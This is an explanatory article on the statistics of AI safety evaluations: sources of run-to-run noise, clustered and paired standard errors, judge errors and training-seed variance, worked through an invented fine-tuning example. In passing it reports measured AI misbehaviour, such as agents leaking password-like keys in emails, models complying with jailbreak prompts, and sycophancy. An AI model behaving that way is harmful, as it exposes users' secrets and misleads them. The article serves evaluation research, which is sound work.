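# Detecting real effects of safety interventions from noisy evaluation data and many runs

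## What an evaluation run is and what counts as an effect

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves in situations where it could do harm. Evaluators give the system a set of prompts, tasks or simulated situations and count how often it does something unsafe. Developers also use these tests to find out whether a change to a model, such as extra training or new instructions, has made it behave more safely. But a model given the same test twice often behaves differently, so a lower count after the change may be luck. AI evaluators therefore average over many runs of a model. Climate scientists use a similar approach to detect the cooling that follows volcanic eruptions, because temperatures also rise and fall for other reasons. They align temperature records around the dates of many eruptions and average them, a method called superposed epoch analysis.

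*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). For example, a model may be able to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrain from doing so. Safety interventions usually aim to change propensities. Researchers cannot yet rigorously determine propensities from a model's internal workings, so evaluators measure them by observing its behaviour across many situations.

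A joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes is a fairly typical example of an evaluation. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three AI agents (models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as email and databases) 12 routine jobs, such as processing refunds and preparing for a new employee's arrival. Nobody attacked the agents. A second language model played the user, and another judged the full record of each job against a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any password-like key appeared in an email. None of the agents was both fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. An agent that breaks down before it reaches the risky step leaks nothing, and so looks safe. In these cases, the institutes left the affected criteria out of the safety percentage and separately counted how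 often this happened. A "rate of unsafe behaviour" therefore depends on what the evaluators include in the denominator, as well as on chance.

An *intervention* is a change meant to make a model behave more safely: a fine-tune (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples), a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's), or a warning placed in the task. A *scenario* is one test case. A *run* is one execution of a model on one scenario, and a *pass* is one sweep through all the scenarios, with one run each. A comparison has two *arms*, one with the intervention and one without. These terms vary in the literature. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for scenario and "trial" for run, and some papers use "run" for a whole pass.

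### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model produces text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Each draw affects every later one, so in an agent that takes dozens of steps, a small early slip can lead to a different course of action. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that outputs still vary at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. The network, a group of government bodies from ten members including the United States and the European Union, advises evaluators to run several trials per test item.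 Its guide covers capability tests and excludes propensity tests, but the reason for the advice applies to both.

Each scenario therefore has its own underlying rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question *i* as a sum of two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score the model would get if it answered the same question over and over, and ε_i is the random remainder, which averages to zero. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 30% of runs of a scenario, and each run scores 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe. Then x_i is 0.3, which no single run can score, and ε_i is +0.7 in an unsafe run and −0.3 in a safe one.

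### The effect, and the claim behind it

In an invented example, a team fine-tunes a model for safety and compares it with the original on 40 scenarios, running each model 10 times per scenario, for 400 runs per model. The original acts unsafely in 48 runs (12%) and the fine-tuned model in 32 (8%), a difference of 4 percentage points, or a third of the original rate.

Those 4 points are an estimate of the effect. If every scenario could be repeated without limit, the effect would be the rate of unsafe action without the fine-tune minus the rate with it, averaged over the scenarios. The team can never observe this number, but its estimates can get closer to it.

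Besides the rate per run, a team could compare the chance that a model misbehaves at least once in ten attempts, which a hospital or a bank might care about. If every scenario in the invented example had the same underlying rate, 12% per run would mean a 72% chance of at least one unsafe action in ten runs, and 8% would mean 57%. The effect of the same fine-tune would then be about 15 points instead of 4. Anthropic gives a similar calculation for reliability, in which an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Both measures are valid, so a team has to say which one it is using.

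It also has to say what it imagines as repeated, because "over unlimited repetition" can stand for several different claims.

| What the team imagines repeating | Claim about the fine-tune | What the invented comparison contains |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of these two models on these 40 scenarios | It lowers the unsafe rate on these scenarios | 10 runs per scenario in each arm |
| The choice of scenarios as well | It lowers the unsafe rate in situations of this kind | 40 scenarios |
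| The fine-tuning as well | The training recipe produces safer models | 1 fine-tuned model |
| The choice of original model as well | The recipe works on other models too | 1 original model |

The *unit of replication* is what a team must repeat independently for its claim to generalise. It is the run in the first row, the scenario in the second, the training seed in the third and the model in the fourth. The training seed is the random starting value of a training run, and it makes two models from one recipe differ. Eight hundred runs from a single training seed therefore count as only one example for a claim about the recipe.

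The first two rows have names in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is always harder to estimate precisely because the choice of questions adds random variation, and NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats the questions as if they had been drawn at random from an imagined wider universe, but evaluators mostly write scenarios by hand or use what is available. A claim about "situations of this kind" therefore depends on how closely the scenarios resemble those situations.

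Researchers have known for some years that a result from one trained model may not hold for the recipe that produced it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguished the "artifact", the particular model being tested, from the procedure that made it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data, so that others could check whether an intervention works reliably or only on one particular copy. But Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found only three that reported results from more than one training run.

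The claims a team needs depend on the decision it is making. A developer about to release this particular model needs the claim about situations of this kind, because users will go beyond the 40 scenarios, but doesn't need the recipe claim. A researcher who recommends the fine-tune to other laboratories needs the claims in the last two rows.

### The naive calculation

The simplest analysis of the invented example ignores all of this and treats the 400 runs in each arm as 400 independent observations.

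If the team ran the original model another 400 times, it would probably not count exactly 48 unsafe runs again. It might count 43, or 55. The *standard error* is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the value it estimates. For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, Miller gives the formula

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed rate and n the number of independent observations. For the original model this is √(0.12 × 0.88/400), or 1.6 points, and for the fine-tuned model √(0.08 × 0.92/400), or 1.4 points. The difference between the arms inherits the uncertainty of both. If the errors in the two arms are unrelated, their squares add, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum: 2.1 points.

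A *confidence interval* turns this into a range. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives −0.1 to 8.1 points. The 95% means that over many repeated experiments, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true effect. In the invented example, the data are consistent both with a fine-tune that removes two thirds of the unsafe actions and with one that has no effect.

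The *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference of at least 4 points, in either direction, if the fine-tune had no effect. To calculate it, the team divides the estimate by its standard error, which gives 1.89, and looks up how often a normal (bell-shaped) distribution yields a value at least that far from zero. The resulting p-value is about 0.06.

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. This threshold is meant to limit *false positives* (Type I errors), in which a team announces an effect that does not exist. If an intervention does nothing, a team that follows the convention will still announce an effect 5% of the time. In a *false negative* (Type II error), a team fails to detect a real effect. In safety work, a false positive leads a developer to rely on an ineffective safeguard, while a false negative may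 lead it to discard a fine-tune that would have prevented a third of the unsafe actions. For a given number of runs, lowering the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

By the usual convention, the invented fine-tune narrowly fails to show a significant improvement. With 31 unsafe runs in the second arm instead of 32, the same formula gives a p-value of 0.043, and the team could have reported the improvement as significant. One run in 800 changes the verdict, which is a good reason to report the estimate and its interval as well.

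Many published evaluations omit even this simple analysis. Miller wrote in 2024 that most question-and-answer tests still lacked error bars, and *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* criticises the lack of statistical rigour more generally.

### What a p-value of 0.06 does not mean

A p-value of 0.06 is calculated by assuming that the fine-tune is useless, so it cannot be the probability that the fine-tune is useless, and 94% is not the probability that it works. Calculating those probabilities also requires knowing how likely the fine-tune was to work before the test. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 fine-tunes, of which 90 do nothing, and its tests detect half of the ten that work. At the 0.05 threshold, four or five of the useless ones will show a significant effect in one direction or the other, along with five of the working ones. Nearly half of the laboratory's significant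 results are then false.

The p-value of 0.06 also does not predict what a second experiment would find. If the true effect were the 4 points observed, an identical comparison would be significant slightly less than half the time. Nor does the p-value measure the size of the effect, because it also depends on the number of runs. Even a trivial effect produces a tiny p-value with enough runs, and a large effect can produce a high one when there are few. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the fine-tune failed, since the interval includes effects as large as 8.1 points.

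### What the calculation leaves open

All these figures assume that the runs are independent, and there is good reason to doubt that. If the model nearly always handles a scenario safely, a tenth run on it adds little to the first nine. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems, and on average about 80% of the problems came out the same way in all five runs. For a claim about new problems, an interval that treated every run as independent was about half as wide as it should have been. For a claim about those 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as it should have been, because it included lasting differences in difficulty as if they were noise. These are coding results at one fairly low temperature, and the proportions may be quite different for unsafe behaviour. But the 2.1 points in the invented example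 could be too low or too high, depending on whether the claim is about new scenarios or the ones tested.

Whether 400 runs per arm are enough depends on the smallest effect the team would want to detect, and the calculation doesn't include that number.

The p-value is also valid only if the team planned one comparison, made it and reported it. The team may have tried two other fine-tunes first, counted unsafe actions in several ways, or dropped a few scenarios after looking at the results, then reported 48 against 32 because it was the most favourable outcome. In that case, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than 6% of the time, and the two counts wouldn't be enough to work out how much more.

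## Where run-to-run variation comes from

An unsafe rate can change because the software samples different tokens, the model runs on different hardware, or a tool responds differently. It can also change if a team chooses other scenarios, words them differently, scores the outputs with another judge, or retrains the model from a different random start. Repeated runs reveal only the variation from factors that change between them. Ten runs of one model on fixed prompts show how much the rate varies with token sampling, hardware and tools, but not how it would change with different scenarios, wording, judges or training runs.

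### Token sampling

An evaluator can see the effect of token sampling by running the same model on the same prompts several times with the same settings. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, in which AI agents try to fix 500 real software problems and automated checks test each fix. They combined three language models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperatures, then made ten passes with each of the 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs, which they call trajectories.

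Within a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, one unchanged configuration of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, fixed 21.4% of the problems in its worst pass and 26.4% in its best. The standard deviation of the pass scores (their typical distance from the average) ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5. At 1.5 points, two single passes of the same agent typically differ by about 2 points, so a 2-point improvement measured from one pass per version may be only run-to-run variation.

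In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports that one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks. A single task, where the advantage was 0.300, accounted for the lead. When she ran everything three times, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the two configurations tied on that task. The trailing configuration had had an unusually bad first attempt.

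Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token and found that the two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one agent at temperature 1.0, the median divergence was at the fifth token. They expect runs to vary more on longer tasks, because an early difference has more steps in which to spread, but they did not test this.

These are coding data, and failing to fix a bug is not unsafe behaviour. The closest equivalent for safety is *The Instability of Safety*, in which Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five sampling seeds (starting values for the random token draws, unrelated to training) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more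 than one label across the 20 answers.

The overall refusal rate can vary by less than 18 to 28 points, because changes on different requests partly cancel, and because a request is more likely to change label at least once the more often an evaluator repeats it. The changes were very unevenly distributed across requests. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label. By that definition, about 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Extra runs therefore add the most information on borderline requests and very little on requests that a model always refuses.

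### Hardware and serving

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws but not all of the variation. In data from Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation between passes at temperature zero was 1.0 to 1.8 points. It was at least as high as at the model's usual temperature for all six pairings of model and scaffold, although each figure is rough because it rests on only ten passes.

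Runs vary because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. That order can change with the hardware and with how many requests a provider processes together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can decide which token the software picks when two are almost equally probable.

Two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same bug at temperature zero produced identical text for the first 93 tokens. Then one run planned to search for a particular piece of code, and the other planned to look through the source code more generally. The first run searched a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

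Larsen found the same thing with refusals. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests still changed label across five attempts, compared with about 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. Some of those changes came from the judge rather than the model.

Setting the temperature to zero is an easy way to reduce noise, but it can also change the behaviour under test. One agent in the coding study fixed 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and only 20.4% at temperature zero. If users will use the model at temperature 1.0, the score at temperature zero doesn't measure the performance they will get, however precise it is.

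An evaluator can isolate this layer by running prompts at temperature zero without any tools and comparing the texts directly, before a judge sees them. Any difference must then come from hardware or serving. Repeating the test on another machine or through another provider shows whether those matter too. Providers also update their models over time. Repeating the test on a single afternoon will miss this drift, and Jarmak points out that local repetition cannot remove it. A team that tests the original model in March and the fine-tuned one in June may also be comparing two versions of the provider's software. Running both arms in the same period, in mixed order, avoids most of this problem.

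### The tool environment

An agent's results also depend on things outside the model. A command may time out, a search may return different results, or a web page may have changed since the last run. When a second language model plays the user, as in the data-leakage test, its replies can vary too.

There is little evidence on how much the environment contributes to run-to-run variation. Bjarnason and colleagues name tool execution and timing as possible causes, but their design doesn't separate these from token sampling or hardware. An evaluator could separate them by recording the actions from one run and replaying them in several fresh copies of the environment. If the tools return different results for identical actions, the environment is a source of noise.

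Each run has to start from a fresh copy of the environment. If one run leaves behind a changed file or a sent email that the next run can see, the runs may not be independent, and formulas that assume independence no longer apply.

### The choice of scenarios

Repeating the same 40 scenarios gives a team no direct evidence about other scenarios. Every pass in the coding study used the same 500 problems, so the spread of 0.7 to 1.8 points doesn't include the variation that would come from choosing different problems.

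Safety tests are often so small that their results depend heavily on which prompts they include. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, reviewed tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Commonly used sets contain 100 to 500 prompts, and some researchers use only 40 or 50 of these. If half of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate on similar prompts is 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues expect the real uncertainty to be larger, because their calculation assumes that the model always gives the same answer to a prompt, and because real users write prompts unlike those in the test.

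Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of chance involved. *Prediction noise* comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. *Data noise* comes from having drawn one set of questions rather than another. Together they make up the *total noise*. The separation uses a standard result called the law of total variance (variance is the square of the standard deviation):

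Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A])

Here A is the score of a single run, x is the question and ε is the randomness in the answer. The first term on the right is the data variance, which measures how much the model's average score varies from question to question. The second term is the prediction variance, which measures how much the scores on each question vary around that question's average, averaged over all the questions.

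Suppose two models each act unsafely in 10% of runs, so each has a total variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The first model always acts unsafely in one scenario out of ten and never in the others. All of its variance is data variance, so running a scenario a second time adds no information. The second model has a 10% chance of acting unsafely in each scenario. All of its variance is prediction variance, so rerunning an old scenario adds as much information as running a new one. Real models fall somewhere in between, and a team with only one run per scenario cannot tell where.

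Several runs per scenario let the evaluator separate data variance from prediction variance, but the estimate needs a correction. Averaging over K runs still leaves some prediction noise in each scenario's observed rate. The variance of these rates across scenarios is therefore the data variance plus the prediction variance divided by K, and the evaluator has to subtract the second term. In one of Wang's checks, with five answers per question, estimates of the data variance made without this subtraction were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions doesn't reduce the error, because the same bias is present in every one of them.

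Wang measured these components for differences between two models that answered the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels much of the data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the prediction noise in these differences was about twice the data noise. On SWE-bench Verified, the prediction noise was about six times the data noise for two versions of a coding model trained from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training).

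The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on settings such as temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Where prediction noise dominates, extra runs of the same scenarios can make a comparison much more precise. Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, so the pattern may not hold when a safety fine-tune is compared with its original model. The two models are closely related, which suggests a large ratio of prediction noise to data noise, but a fine-tune that changes behaviour in only some kinds of scenario would add data noise that subtracting one model's scores from the other's cannot cancel.

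### Prompt wording

Evaluations usually include only one wording of each scenario, though the writer could have chosen many others. Repeating the same prompt doesn't show how much the results depend on that wording. To measure this, an evaluator has to write several versions with the same meaning, run each one several times, and check whether results differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

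Prompt formatting can have a large effect on scores in tests of ability. Jarmak cites work by Sclar and colleagues (2023), who changed only the formatting of prompts in 53 mostly simple tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76. These were mostly classification tasks, in which a model assigns an input to a category, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that works for an hour.

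There is much less evidence on safety-related behaviour. In mid-2026 a small group tested 26 kinds of rewording on 14 models, measuring honesty, attempted persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They ran each original prompt 20 times and each reworded one four times. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's scores more than repeating the same prompt did. The pattern was weaker in the other two tests, and the direction of the changes was mostly inconsistent. Only one kind of rewording, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently made models more sycophantic. The project took five days and used only seven original prompts, so it gives some reason to test for wording effects but no reliable estimate of their size.

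The text that surrounds a prompt, which users don't usually see, also affects results. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated jailbreak method against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. They varied the template that marks where the user's message begins and ends, the filter for unusual characters, and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and was 47% without the recommended system prompt. These differences could easily appear between two laboratories that believe they are running the same test, but one laboratory would not find them by repeating its own set-up.

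When both arms use the same wording and set-up, easier prompts in one arm can't explain a difference between them. But the intervention may still work better with that wording than with others. Spreading the runs over several versions of each scenario makes the result depend less on one writer's choices.

### The judge

A person or a model has to judge whether each output is unsafe. In large evaluations the judge is usually another language model, which can err in two ways.

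A judge may give different verdicts on the same text. An evaluator can measure this by submitting the same outputs twice. One model had seemed to change its answer to 81 requests at temperature zero, and Larsen found by this method that the judge alone caused the apparent change in at least 9 of them. Averaging reduces this error, as it does other random noise.

A judge may also be consistently wrong about a certain kind of answer, and averaging doesn't correct that. Only a comparison with other judges or with human labels will reveal the error. Larsen compared two judge models on the same answers and found that they agreed 89.1% of the time. The share of requests to Llama 3.1 8B that changed label at least once was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with the other, so the measured amount of noise also depended on the judge.

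Judges can make different mistakes on different models, which may distort a comparison between arms more than mistakes shared by both arms would. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges on more than five million outputs from 25 models. The two judges' success rates differed by up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 points for particular models. The gap varied even among four models descended from Mistral 7B. A safety fine-tune often changes a model's tone and phrasing, so it may change the judge's error rate as well as the model's behaviour.

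Beyer and colleagues show how an automated judge's errors can make two models look more different than they are. They used published results, read off a chart, for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to the judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5% of the requests and Claude to 78.9%, with a p-value of about 0.004. According to human labels, the rates were 92% and 90%, with a p-value of about 0.38. The judge had underestimated the safety of both models, but Claude's by much more. More runs with the same judge would have lowered the p-value further without making the conclusion more accurate.

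### The training seed

The repetitions described so far all use the same trained model. To find out how much the training seed matters, a team has to train the model again with different seeds.

Few safety researchers have repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds, and the results vary. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared models from five such runs. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful than its original, but the size of the increase varied across seeds. The spread was greater at temperature 0.7, where token sampling adds to the differences between the trained models.

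*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports results for three fine-tuning recipes with two seeds each, measured up to 12 times during training. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, and 8.0 points for the rate of refusing harmless ones. These are the largest gaps from many comparisons, so a typical gap would be smaller. But with only two seeds per recipe, the researchers may well have missed unusual outcomes.

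In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often 150 small models failed to refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. They used 25 sets of pretraining data (the general text from which a model first learns language), trained three models separately on each set, and gave each model the same safety training twice with different seeds. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variance in the failure rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%, though the last figure is uncertain, with an interval from 11% to 37%. About half of the variance therefore came from randomness rather than developers' choices, but these shares depend on how different the 25 data sets were.

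Even ten thousand runs of one fine-tuned model are a single observation of the training recipe. If a team calculates a standard error from all ten thousand, it will be tiny. That standard error correctly describes the uncertainty in this model's unsafe rate on these scenarios, but it doesn't measure how much the rate would differ in the next model from the same recipe. Ecologists call this mistake about the unit of replication pseudoreplication.

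Jarmak recounts that in a 2018 experiment, Reimers and Gurevych compared single scores from two identical systems and found "significant" differences at the 0.05 level in up to 26% of comparisons. The test correctly detected that the two particular scores differed, but with only one score per method, it could not show that one method was better than the other.

### The invented example in components

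The first section used an invented example of a fine-tune, with unsafe rates of 12% before and 8% after. Continuing that example requires assumptions about each of these sources, and the values below are also invented.

| Source of variation in the invented example | Assumed size |
|---|---|
| Differences between scenarios | variance of 0.027 in each arm |
| Differences between runs of the same scenario | variance of 0.063 per run |
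| Correlation between the two arms' scenario rates | 0.9 |
| Differences between training seeds | standard deviation of 3 points |

The first two add up to 0.09, the total variance for an average unsafe rate of 10%, which is halfway between the rates of the two arms. A variance of 0.027 means the scenarios' underlying unsafe rates typically lie about 16 percentage points from their average. Because no rate can be below zero, most scenarios must be almost always safe, and a few must often be unsafe. The correlation of 0.9 means that mostly the same scenarios lead to unsafe behavior in both models.

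With one run per scenario, prediction noise would contribute √(0.063/40), or 4.0 points, to the standard error of each arm's rate, and data noise would contribute √(0.027/40), or 2.6 points. The team made ten runs per scenario, which reduces the prediction noise to 1.3 points. The data noise stays at 2.6 points regardless of the number of runs, and only more scenarios would reduce it.

The balance reverses for the difference between the arms. The high correlation reduces the variance between scenarios to 2 × 0.027 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.0054, while the variance between runs doubles to 0.126. Per run, prediction noise is then nearly five times as large as data noise, measured in standard deviations. This is between the ratios of two and six that Wang measured for mathematics and coding, so the assumptions are at least not unusual.

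The figure of 3 points for variation between training seeds is harder to justify from the few published results, and may be too high for a rate of unsafe answers. If it is right, and the recipe produces models with an average unsafe rate of 8%, about one model in three would fall below 5% or above 11%. Ten thousand runs of the team's one fine-tuned model would reduce the prediction noise in its rate to a quarter of a point, but the team still wouldn't know whether that model was typical of the recipe or unusually safe.

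## Pooling runs into one estimate

The team in the invented example has 800 scores of 0 or 1 and wants to combine them into one estimate of the fine-tune's effect. The estimate is 4 points no matter how the team groups the runs, but its standard error ranges from 1.8 to 4.1 points, depending on which runs the team treats as independent and what it wants to claim.

### Averaging over runs or over scenarios

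The plain average adds up all the scores in an arm and divides by the number of runs:

plain average = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij

Here s_ij is the score of run *j* in scenario *i*, and n is the total number of runs. The team could instead average within each scenario first, then across the N scenarios:

average of scenario averages = (1/N) Σ_i [(1/K_i) Σ_j s_ij]

K_i is the number of runs in scenario *i*. With ten runs in every scenario, both formulas give the same result. They differ when some scenarios have more runs than others, for instance because some runs crashed or the team repeated the cases that worried it most.

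For example, the original model might have acted unsafely in 8 of its 10 runs of one scenario. If the team ran that scenario another 100 times and counted 80 more unsafe runs, the plain average would rise from 12% to 25.6% (128 of 500), although the model hadn't changed. The average of scenario averages would stay at 12%. This second average is usually the better choice, because the number of runs reflects the team's budget and interests rather than how often a situation arises. But it is noisier, because a scenario with two remaining runs counts as much as one with ten.

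### Clustered standard errors

The naive calculation treated the 400 runs in each arm as independent. Miller warns against this, because several answers to one question are not independent draws. He recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. A cluster is a group of observations that have something in common, such as all the runs of one scenario. The formula adds a term to the naive standard error:

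SE_clustered = √( SE_naive² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here s_ic is the score of run *i* in cluster *c*, and s̄ is the overall average. For every pair of runs in a cluster, the extra term multiplies their differences from the average. The product is positive if both runs are safe or both are unsafe, and negative if they differ. When runs in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the naive figure is about right. When they always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation.

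Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests that contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was 1.34 points and its naive one was 0.44, which is the basis for Anthropic's report that clustered errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones. The clustered error was 1.88 times the naive one on MGSM, which presents each of 250 math problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage.

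In the invented example, the team can avoid the triple sum because every scenario has ten runs. It averages the runs within each scenario and treats the 40 averages as observations. Under the assumptions in the previous section, the variance of these averages is 0.027 + 0.063/10 = 0.0333. The standard error of one arm's rate is therefore √(0.0333/40), or 2.9 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(2.9² + 2.9²), or 4.1 points. The 400 runs in each arm give only as much precision as about 108 independent runs.

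### Paired differences

The 4.1 points would be right if each arm had its own 40 scenarios. That situation arises when a team compares its model with a score that another laboratory published for different test cases. But here both models faced the same scenarios, so the team can subtract one model's rate from the other's in each scenario and analyse the 40 differences. Miller's formula for the *paired* standard error is

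SE_paired = √( [1/(N − 1)] Σ_i (d_i − d̄)² / N )

where d_i is the difference in scenario *i* and d̄ is the average difference. Subtraction cancels the variation that the two models share, leaving the differences in how they respond and the noise between runs.

In the invented example, the variance of the underlying differences is 0.0054, and the variance between runs is 0.126 for one run in each arm. With ten runs per scenario, the observed differences have a variance of 0.0054 + 0.126/10 = 0.018, which is a standard deviation of 13.4 points. Dividing by √40 gives a standard error of 2.1 points.

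The paired standard error equals the naive one only by coincidence. The naive calculation divides the variance between scenarios by 400 instead of 40, which makes that part ten times too small. Pairing also makes it ten times smaller, but correctly, because the assumed correlation of 0.9 between the two models' scenario rates means that nine tenths of this variance cancels. With a correlation of 0.7, the paired standard error would be 2.7 points, while the naive one would still be 2.1.

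Miller also gives a version for readers who have only the two arms' standard errors and the correlation r between their observed scores:

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r )

If the two arms have equal standard errors, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction r. Miller's illustration gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives one half. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests. Pairing would therefore reduce the standard error by about 16% to 45% without more runs. A fine-tuned model probably resembles its original more closely than two frontier models resemble each other, so the gain may be larger in safety comparisons.

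Pairing works especially well when combined with repeated runs. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With one answer per problem and no pairing, their scores have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing the scores or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

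Comparing the two arms' separate confidence intervals loses this advantage. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, points out that checking by eye whether error bars overlap doesn't show which condition is better. In the invented example, each arm's interval extends 5.7 points either side of its rate. If the fine-tuned model had acted unsafely in 6% of runs instead of 8%, the paired difference would have been clearly significant, but the two intervals would still have overlapped widely.

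#### Related scenarios

Scenarios may also be related to each other. A writer might produce 40 scenarios by inventing eight situations and writing five close variants of each. The team should then cluster by situation, and Miller provides a formula that combines clustering with pairing:

SE_paired, clustered = (1/n) √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

Here n is the number of scenarios and each cluster *c* is one situation. If the fine-tune had exactly the same effect on all five variants, the standard error in the invented example would rise from 2.1 to 3.1 points. Anthropic advises clustering on whatever the evaluator drew independently, such as the passage in a reading test.

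#### Small samples

All these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. Forty scenarios may be too few for this approximation to hold, especially if most of them almost never lead to unsafe behaviour. Wang cites Bowyer and colleagues (2025), who found the approximation unreliable below a few hundred questions, though he adds that with 100 questions the errors are significant only in the tails of the distribution.

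The bootstrap, a popular alternative, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data. Based on his simulations, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. His software selects methods suited to small samples and reports no statistics below 15 items. A team with 40 scenarios should therefore treat a p-value of 0.04 or 0.06 as approximate, even after clustering and pairing correctly.

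### Adding the training seed

The paired standard error of 2.1 points describes one fine-tuned model. To claim that the training recipe makes models safer, the team also has to allow for a lucky training seed. The assumed standard deviation of 3 points between seeds adds 0.03², or 0.0009, to the squared standard error of 0.00045, which raises the standard error to 3.7 points. Because the team trained only one model, it cannot estimate the 3 points from its own data and has to take the figure from other experiments or guess.

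Alternatively, the team could train five models from the recipe and divide the same 400 runs among them, giving each model two runs per scenario. The seed variance would be 0.0009/5, or 0.00018, and the standard error √(0.00045 + 0.00018), or 2.5 points. This requires four more training runs but no more test runs. The team could also estimate the variation between seeds from its own data. Five models would give only a rough estimate, so the confidence interval should extend somewhat more than 1.96 standard errors to either side.

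| Treatment of the runs in the invented example | Squared standard error | Standard error | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs independent | 2 × 0.09/400 | 2.1 points | This fine-tuned model is safer in situations of this kind, but only if every run used a different scenario |
| Clustered by scenario, unpaired | 2 × (0.027/40 + 0.063/400) | 4.1 points | This fine-tuned model is safer in situations of this kind, if each arm had its own 40 scenarios |
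| Paired by scenario | 0.0054/40 + 0.126/400 | 2.1 points | This fine-tuned model is safer in situations of this kind, with the same 40 scenarios in both arms |
| Paired, with one training seed | 0.00045 + 0.0009 | 3.7 points | The recipe makes this original model safer, judged from one fine-tuned model |
| Paired, with five training seeds | 0.00045 + 0.0009/5 | 2.5 points | The recipe makes this original model safer, judged from five fine-tuned models |

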